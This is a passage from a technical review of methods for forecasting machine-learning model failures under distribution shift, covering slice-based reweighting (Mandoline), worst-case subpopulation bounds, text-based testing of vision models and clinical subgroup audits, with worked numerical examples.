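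$$\sum_c (q_c - p_c)\, e_c \;+\; \sum_c q_c\, (e'_c - e_c) \;+\; \nu\, e_{\text{new}}.$$

The first sum is the effect of slices growing or shrinking, the second is the effect of the model doing better or worse within them, and the last term is the effect of the new inputs. Source data can supply the error rates for the first sum but not for the rest.

Take a slice with a 40% error rate that grows from 5% of the data to 30%, while the error rate elsewhere stays at 4%. The total error rises from

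$$0.05 \times 40\% + 0.95 \times 4\% = 5.8\% \quad\text{to}\quad 0.30 \times 40\% + 0.70 \times 4\% = 14.8\%.$$

Anyone who had found the slice and knew how much it would grow could have predicted this 9-point rise. If the error observed after the shift is 22%, the slice's growth leaves 7.2 points unexplained. Any of the following changes would account for the difference.

| What else changed | Size of the change needed |
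|---|---|
| The model got worse on the slice | Error rises from 40% to 64% |
| The model got worse on everything else | Error rises from 4% to 14.3% |
| Unfamiliar images replaced 10% of the data, all outside the slice | Error on these images is 76% |

These need different fixes. More training data for the slice would help if the model got worse on it, but would do little about a problem in the other 70% of the data.

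A small labelled sample from the target can narrow down the cause. Of 300 random target images, about 90 would belong to the slice and 210 would not. A 64% error rate in the slice would have a standard error of about 5 points, and a 14.3% error rate outside it would have a standard error of 2.4 points, so both would be clearly distinguishable from the original 40% and 4%. But unfamiliar images would produce the same 14.3% error rate outside the slice, so someone would also have to look at the errors. If unfamiliar images were the cause, they would account for about 23 of the 30 errors outside the slice.

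### Forecasts and diagnoses

A study tests whether slices predict failures only if the researchers fix the slices before they see the model's errors on the shifted data. If they search the shifted data for slices, the result is a diagnosis, which may explain a failure and help repair the model but can't show that anyone could have predicted the failure. For example, Halimi and colleagues studied X-rays from several hospitals, but they clustered the test images, so their frequency-spectrum clusters are a diagnosis.

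A forecast of failures can use unlabeled inputs from the target, since a hospital has its X-rays long before it has confirmed every diagnosis. A full test of slice discovery as a forecast would rank the discovered slices by their error rates at the source and compare this ranking with the one at the target, which CAPRA's test on handheld photographs did not do. The slices would also have to predict failures better than a simpler method, such as flagging the inputs on which the model is least confident.

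### Reweighting the source data

Chen, Goel and colleagues (2022), in *Mandoline*, estimate a model's accuracy on unlabelled target data from labelled source data. The user writes slicing functions, each of which answers a yes-or-no question about an input, such as whether a photograph is blurry. If $g(x)$ is the list of answers for input $x$, and $p_s$ and $p_t$ give the frequency of that list in the source and the target, the estimated error is

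$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(x_i)\, \ell(x_i, y_i), \qquad w(x) = \frac{p_t(g(x))}{p_s(g(x))},$$

where $\ell$ is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. In the example above, images in the slice get a weight of $0.30/0.05 = 6$ and the others get $0.70/0.95 \approx 0.74$. The estimate is then 14.8%, the part of the new error that the slice's growth explains.

The slicing functions can't use the true label because the target data is unlabeled. Domino's slices do use it, so an auditor would first have to redefine them without it, for example by changing "pneumothorax without a drain" to "patients without a drain".

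The ratio gets harder to estimate when there are several overlapping slices. Eight slices give 256 possible combinations of slice membership, many of which will be rare or absent in the source. Chen and colleagues therefore build the weight from one factor per slice, plus one for each pair of slices that the user says are related. They choose the factors so that each slice is as common in the reweighted source data as in the target. If the user knows roughly how often a slicing function is wrong, the method can correct for those errors.

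A more common approach, importance weighting on the whole input, needs no slices but becomes unreliable when the source and target differ in irrelevant ways. If every target X-ray carried a hospital logo that rarely appeared at the source, the few source images with the logo would get enormous weights. Slicing functions avoid this because they don't depend on the logo. In one such synthetic test, the error of importance weighting was larger than the difference between source and target it was meant to estimate.

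### What reweighting assumes

The method assumes that the same input would get the same label with the same probability in both places, and that every slice in the target also occurs at the source. It also needs the slices to capture all the relevant changes. Chen and colleagues prove an upper limit on the error of the estimate, and its first term is

$$\int \big|\, p_t(h \mid g) - p_s(h \mid g) \,\big|\; p_t(g)\, dx,$$

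where $h$ stands for relevant properties that change between source and target but that the user left out. This term is zero only if those properties are distributed within each slice as they were before. More source data can't reduce it.

The other terms cover sampling error, which grows with the largest weight, and mistakes in the correction for faulty slicing functions. With 1,000 source images in the running example, only 50 belong to the slice, and each counts six times. The reweighted estimate has a standard error of about 2.1 points, compared with 0.7 for the unweighted error. The unexplained 7.2 points are therefore too large to be chance if the 22% comes from a large sample. If the slice had grown from 0.5% to 30%, only five source images would have determined most of the estimate.

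The table shows how far three estimates were from the true accuracy on the target, in percentage points. Classifier-based weighting trains a classifier to tell source from target inputs and converts its output into weights.

| Shift | Unadjusted source accuracy | Classifier-based weighting | Mandoline |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, more blurry faces | 1.74 | 0.53 | 0.16 |
| CivilComments, different mix of groups mentioned | 1.62 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
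| SNLI to MNLI, wider range of texts | 6.2 | 5.5 | 3.6 |

For CelebA, the experimenters resampled the images to raise the share of blurry faces from 1% to 30%. The model was right on 97.5% of the sharp faces and 91% of the blurry ones, and weighting these accuracies by the new shares gives 95.6%. They shifted CivilComments in the same way. Resampling guaranteed that only the proportions changed, so these two tests show that the arithmetic works in that case.

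The shift from SNLI to MNLI is a real shift between two datasets of sentence pairs, where a model must decide whether one sentence follows from the other. Across eight models, the accuracy estimates were off by 3.6 points on average and 5.9 at most. Ranking the models by these estimates gave the correct order except among the top three, whose true accuracies were within a point of each other.

### A slice can change on the inside

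Whether a shift changes a slice's size or its error rate depends partly on how finely the data is divided. Chen and colleagues show this with HANS, a set of sentence pairs in which the second sentence reuses words from the first. The second sentence doesn't follow from the first in only 1.7% of SNLI pairs with this kind of overlap, compared with half of the pairs in HANS.

Suppose a model is right on 95% of the overlapping pairs where the second sentence follows from the first and on 10% of those where it doesn't. Its accuracy on all overlapping pairs is then 93.6% with SNLI's proportions and 52.5% with those of HANS. If a single slice covered all overlapping pairs, its error rate would jump from 6% to almost 50%. With separate slices for the two kinds of pair, neither error rate would change, and reweighting them would give the correct accuracy on overlapping pairs.

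Chen and colleagues moved 1% of HANS into the source data to give it some examples of the missing kind. With only a slice for overlap, the estimate was off by 16.9 points. Rough rules for spotting pairs where the second sentence doesn't follow reduced this to 11.8 points, slices for sentence structure to 6.9, and slices for the model's uncertainty to 5.9. Writing such rules requires already knowing what HANS was designed to test, much as identifying a spurious feature requires outside knowledge in the *ZIN* result.

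A final slice cut the error to 0.6 points. It came from a classifier trained to distinguish source from target, which perfectly recognised the HANS pairs that the experimenters had moved into the source. The estimate could then use these labelled pairs. This amounts to measuring accuracy on a small labelled sample of the target, which a hospital with no labels yet does not have.

### Slices made from the model's confidence

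The slices for the real shift from SNLI to MNLI were based on the model's output, so they were not subgroups in the usual sense. Three recorded which class the model predicted, and six grouped the examples by the entropy of its output, which measures how evenly the model spreads probability over the classes. In another test, Chen and colleagues used only the entropy slices to estimate the accuracy of three models, trained on IMDB film reviews, on four other sets of texts. The average error of these estimates ranged from 0.2 points on Amazon reviews to 4.7 on tweets, even though accuracy on the tweets fell by up to 23 points.

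These estimates depend on the model's confidence. Suppose a model is right on 95% of the examples it is confident about and 60% of the others, and that confident examples fall from 80% of the data to 50%. The method lowers its estimate of overall accuracy from 88% to 77.5%. It assumes that the model's accuracy at a given level of confidence is the same before and after the shift. If the model becomes overconfident after the shift and gets only 85% of its confident answers right, the true accuracy is 72.5%.

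The evidence from real shifts therefore supports confidence more than subgroups as a warning sign. The HANS experiment comes closest to comparing the two. Its language-based slices reduced error by 10 points, and the uncertainty slices, applied afterward, reduced it by only one more, but this order means the result doesn't show how well the uncertainty slices would have done alone. These experiments compared the slice-based methods with unadjusted source accuracy and other kinds of importance weighting, but not with an estimate taken directly from the model's confidence.

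### The worst mix of known subgroups

Before a model goes into use, there may be no target data at all. Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, instead estimate how badly the model could do if the mix changed in the least favourable way. The user picks attributes $Z$, such as age, race and region. If $\mu(Z)$ is the average loss for people with attributes $Z$, the worst-case loss is

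$$W_\alpha = \sup_{Q}\; \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim Q}\big[\mu(Z)\big],$$

where $Q$ can be any subpopulation that makes up at least a share $\alpha$ of the source data. This equals the average of $\mu(Z)$ over the worst $\alpha$ of the data.

$W_\alpha$ is the worst-case error when any part of the data can become at most $1/\alpha$ times as common. In the running example, with slice membership as the only attribute, $W_{0.05}$ is 40% because the worst 5% of the data is the slice itself. When the slice grows from 5% to 30% of the data, it becomes six times as common, so the right value is $\alpha = 1/6$, and $W_{1/6}$ is exactly the 14.8% total error after that shift. Mistakenly setting $\alpha$ to the slice's new share, 0.30, gives only 10%, because the worst 30% of the original data contains the whole slice and another 25% from outside it.

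At $\alpha = 0.10$, the worst-case error is 22%, which happens to match the error observed in the example. The calculation assumes that the slice grows tenfold, to half of the data, whereas the slice actually grew sixfold and the rest of the increase in error had another cause. The 22% is an upper limit only if the error for each value of $Z$ stays the same and no new values appear. If the slice's own error rate had risen to 100%, for example, the total error would have been 32.8%.

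Li and colleagues also do the calculation in reverse. The user sets the highest acceptable error and computes the smallest $\alpha$ for which the model meets it. With a maximum error of 15%, the smallest $\alpha$ in the example is 16.4%, so the slice could grow to 30.6% of the data before the model exceeded the limit. An auditor can compare this number with the patient mix expected at a new hospital.

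To estimate $W_\alpha$, Li and colleagues train a model on one part of the data to predict the loss from $Z$. They use this model to pick out the examples with the highest predicted losses in another part, then correct the estimate using the observed losses. This is close to discovering a slice on one split and testing it on another, but it uses recorded attributes instead of an embedding. The theory would also allow $Z$ to be an image or a text.

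A long list of attributes makes the result more cautious. When Li and colleagues used every recorded feature of 4,788 patients taking the blood thinner warfarin, four models for predicting the right dose had up to six times their average error on the worst 5% of patients. That 5% may not resemble the patients of any real clinic.

### A forecast for later satellite images

Li and colleagues tested whether their measure could be used to choose a model for future data. They compared four models that classify satellite images into 62 types of land use. The researchers computed each model's worst-case loss on 11,483 validation images taken up to 2013, then compared the models on 22,108 images from 2016 to 2018. The attributes were the true label and the recorded metadata, including location, region and cloud cover. One model, CLIP WiSE-FT, was built on CLIP, and the other three started from networks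 pretrained on ImageNet.

| Model | Accuracy to 2013 | Loss to 2013 | Accuracy 2016–2018 | Loss 2016–2018 | Accuracy, Africa | Loss, Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP WiSE-FT | 61% | 2.78 | 56% | 2.84 | 38% | 3.08 |
| DenseNet, standard training | 61% | 2.78 | 53% | 3.50 | 33% | 5.41 |
| DenseNet, IRM | 59% | 2.44 | 51% | 2.94 | 31% | 4.46 |
| DPN-68 | 61% | 2.75 | 53% | 3.55 | 31% | 5.61 |

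On the older images, three of the models were indistinguishable by average accuracy, and the DenseNet trained with IRM had the lowest average loss. The CLIP model clearly had the lowest worst-case loss, and it then did best on the later images, both overall and in Africa, the region where all the models were weakest. The worst-case loss was calculated from the older images alone, so it was a real forecast of this result.

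However, the forecast was one correct choice among four models, and earlier work had already reported that CLIP-based models did well on this dataset. It was also about which model would hold up best, not which subgroup would fail. Its groups came from metadata and labels, so it doesn't test slices discovered in an embedding.

The losses in Africa suggest that much of the forecast's success may come from detecting overconfidence that was already visible in the weaker subgroups of the older data. The three ImageNet-based models had higher losses there than a model that gave all 62 classes the same probability, which would have a loss of $\ln 62 \approx 4.13$. They still got about a third of the images right, so they must have been very confident in many wrong answers. The CLIP model was only 5 to 7 points more accurate in Africa, but its loss was far lower.

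### Testing a model with descriptions of missing images

Neither reweighting nor a worst-case bound can assess performance on kinds of input that the source data lacks. Zhang, HaoChen and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnosing and Rectifying Vision Models Using Language*, replace the missing images with text. They train a classifier on CLIP embeddings of images, then give it CLIP embeddings of descriptions made from filled-in templates such as "a photo of a {species} in the {place}". If the classifier treats a description like a matching photograph, its errors on the descriptions show which photographs it would misclassify.

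The offset between images and text in CLIP's space could prevent this from working. Zhang and colleagues find that the offset is nearly constant and roughly perpendicular to the directions in which images differ from each other. When this holds exactly, every image has the same coordinate along the offset, so that coordinate can't help distinguish the classes. They prove that, under these conditions, a linear classifier trained with a penalty on large weights gives that coordinate no weight, so moving from an image to its description leaves the prediction unchanged. Real embeddings fit the conditions only approximately. On MS-COCO, a linear classifier's macro-F1 fell from 67.9% on images to 54.3% on captions, or to 61.7% when they first subtracted each input type's average embedding.

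The three training sets have deliberate gaps. Waterbirds has its usual link between bird type and background. The face dataset, used for gender classification, was 92.8% White and 0.3% Black, or about 50 Black people out of 17,000. The dataset of computer-drawn shapes had only orange triangles and green squares in its training images. The table compares the accuracy predicted from text with the accuracy on real images.

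| Slice | Predicted from text | Measured on images |
|---|---|---|
| Water birds on land | 32.6% | 32.3% |
| Land birds on water | 70.3% | 65.2% |
| Black faces | 91.3% | 90.0% |
| White faces | 94.3% | 96.0% |
| Green triangles | 16.4% | 6.2% |
| Orange squares | 29.9% | 3.4% |
| Pink triangles | 50.4% | 98.6% |
| Red triangles | 56.5% | 99.5% |

The predictions for birds and faces were close, and text also revealed that the model had learned colour instead of shape. But Zhang and colleagues count pink triangles as a correctly identified error slice because the model had never seen pink. A model doesn't necessarily fail on unfamiliar inputs, and this one classified almost all the pink triangles correctly, so they are a false alarm, as red triangles would be.

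Across all combinations of attributes, the rank correlation between performance on text and on images was 0.65 for birds, 0.56 for faces and 0.70 for shapes. Much of this depended on how the text was worded. For faces, the correlation was only 0.08 when each slice was described by one plain list of attributes and performance was measured by accuracy. It improved with fuller sentences and the probability of the correct label as the measure. Someone with no images to check against wouldn't know which wording gives reliable results.

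This counts as a forecast because Zhang and colleagues specified the slices in words and made the predictions without the target images. However, they created the shifts themselves, and the attributes came from the datasets' labels. The method also works only for classifiers built on an embedding shared by images and text, and it can't test properties that are hard to describe, such as texture.

### What Domino missed at the source

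For comparison, Zhang and colleagues ran Domino on data with the same distribution as the training set. On faces, it returned slices of the majority group. On shapes, it found neither the green triangles nor the orange squares. On birds, its descriptions didn't explain the errors, and one mentioned coast guards, though none appeared in the pictures.

Zhang and colleagues then ran Domino on shifted data, where it found the green triangles, the orange squares, and some of the groups of faces on which the model performed poorly, though its descriptions of the faces didn't mention race. This second run diagnosed failures rather than predicting them, since they were already in the data. Zhang and colleagues list pink triangles among the slices Domino missed, but omitting them was correct because the model was 98.6% accurate on them.

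The comparison shows the limits of the source data more than a weakness in Domino's clustering. A search of data containing only orange triangles and green squares can't return a green triangle, whatever algorithm it uses. The text method could return one because someone had given it a list of colours and shapes to combine. The bird data provide a fairer test, since about 5% of each class in the source data appears against the unusual background. But Zhang and colleagues illustrate Domino's slices with example images and give no recovery score, so the test doesn't show how much of the weak groups Domino captured.

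Text can also help repair a predicted weakness before any images of it exist. Zhang and colleagues continued training the bird classifier on descriptions of the weak slices, which raised accuracy from 32.3% to 55.6% on water birds on land and from 65.2% to 82.7% on land birds on water. They say that this outperforms JTT, but JTT scored higher on water birds on land (58.7%), as did group DRO with recorded groups (73.7%). Those two methods need training images from the weak slices, so they can't prepare a model for a combination missing from the training set.

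### Predicting slices near the known ones

*HiBug2* (Chen, Zhao and Xu, 2025) starts from error slices in the validation set and predicts others that the set may not cover. Each slice is a combination of tags, such as a white teddy bear that is sitting. One strategy replaces a tag with the one closest to it in CLIP's text embedding, so "white" might become another pale colour. The other prompts a GPT model to propose combinations that are likely to be hard, without giving it any information about the model under study.

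The table shows how much lower performance was on the predicted slices than overall. The percentages are probably relative, since those in the paper's repair experiments are.

| Strategy | Image classification | Pose estimation | Object detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing a tag | −7.6% | −34.5% | −64.6% |
| Asking a language model | −18.4% | −27.2% | −18.0% |

The predicted slices were clearly harder than average, which could help someone with a small validation set. But the paper doesn't mention a separate target dataset for this experiment, so the result doesn't show that the predictions hold after a shift. The experiment also has no comparison with randomly chosen combinations of tags. Replacing one tag keeps the others, so if a model is bad at all sitting teddy bears, any change of colour will seem to predict a new error slice. A stricter test would check whether the model does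 worse on the new slice than expected from the tags that were kept.

Chen and colleagues also compared the worst slices of different models. Among four object detectors, the worst tenth of the slices overlapped by 86% on average. The overlap was 73% for the pose models and only 31% for the three image classifiers. They suggest that the detectors fail on inherently hard inputs, while the classifiers' failures depend more on their training data. If so, a slice such as partly hidden pedestrians may be more likely to stay difficult in a new city than one that reflects an accidental correlation in the training set. This remains a hypothesis because the experiment compared models without varying the data.

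### Discovered subgroups compared with patient records

In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) asked whether discovered subgroups reveal more than those a hospital can already define from recorded attributes such as age, sex and imaging equipment. They trained a network to detect enlarged hearts using CheXpertPlus, a collection of 223,228 chest X-rays with more than 80 recorded attributes. They then clustered the X-rays using the network's predictions and embeddings from a non-medical model trained on images and text. They compared the resulting 15 subgroups with 17 defined by patient records, other diagnoses and the type of image.

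Accuracy ranged from 0.61 to 0.92 across the discovered subgroups and from 0.80 to 0.94 across the recorded ones. Sensitivity, the share of enlarged hearts that the network detects, ranged from 0.10 to 0.98 across the discovered subgroups and from 0.39 to 0.60 across the recorded ones. The discovered subgroups often matched the type of image, such as lateral views, or the presence of medical devices. Some had no known explanation. Two groups of lateral views had similar recorded attributes but differed by 6 percentage points in accuracy. A radiologist comparing them might find a cause that nobody has recorded.

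The subgroup with an accuracy of 0.61 accounts for much of the contrast between the discovered and recorded subgroups. The network called almost every image in it positive, so sensitivity there was 0.98 and specificity, the share of healthy hearts it correctly cleared, was 0.02. Clustering on the predictions had largely collected the network's positive calls. The figures for the whole test set imply that about 15% of the patients had an enlarged heart and that about 58% of all positive calls were right, so grouping all the positive calls would give an accuracy of about 0.58 without any clustering. If that subgroup is excluded, the lowest accuracy among the discovered subgroups is 0.76, much closer to the 0.80 for the recorded ones.

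The training, validation and test images behind this comparison all come from one collection, so it is an audit at the source and tests no shift. It does show how a subgroup based on predictions could mislead another hospital. Suppose the network kept its overall sensitivity of 0.47 and specificity of 0.94 at a hospital where only 5% of patients have an enlarged heart. The share of its positive calls that are right would fall from 58% to 29%:

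$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.47}{0.05 \times 0.47 + 0.95 \times 0.06} \approx 0.29.$$

The error rate within the subgroup would rise sharply even though the network classified sick and healthy patients as before. A hospital that wants to check a discovered subgroup at another hospital should define it by something visible in the image, such as a pacemaker, and report sensitivity and specificity separately. The second hospital can then count those patients in its own data before confirming any diagnoses.
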